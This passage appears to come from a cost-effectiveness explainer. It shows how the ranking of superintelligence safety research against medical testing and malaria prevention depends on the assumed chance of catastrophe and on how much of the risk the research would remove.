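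| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the superintelligence research | Rank among the three programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,000 | Third |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | Second |
| 1% | 800,000 | First |
| 5% | 4,000,000 | First |

The research becomes a better use of money than medical testing when the chance of catastrophe passes 0.025%, and better than malaria prevention when it passes 0.25%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 5% should therefore spend the money in the same way. The disagreement that matters here is whether the chance is above or below 0.25%, and surveys whose answers depend so heavily on wording can't settle it. Counting future generations as well as people alive today would lower both thresholds.

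The result also depends on how much of the risk the research would remove, which nobody knows either. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could therefore disagree about the budget. If $1 billion removed one ten-thousandth of the risk instead of one hundredth, the research would save an expected 40,000 lives even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, and malaria prevention would be the better choice.
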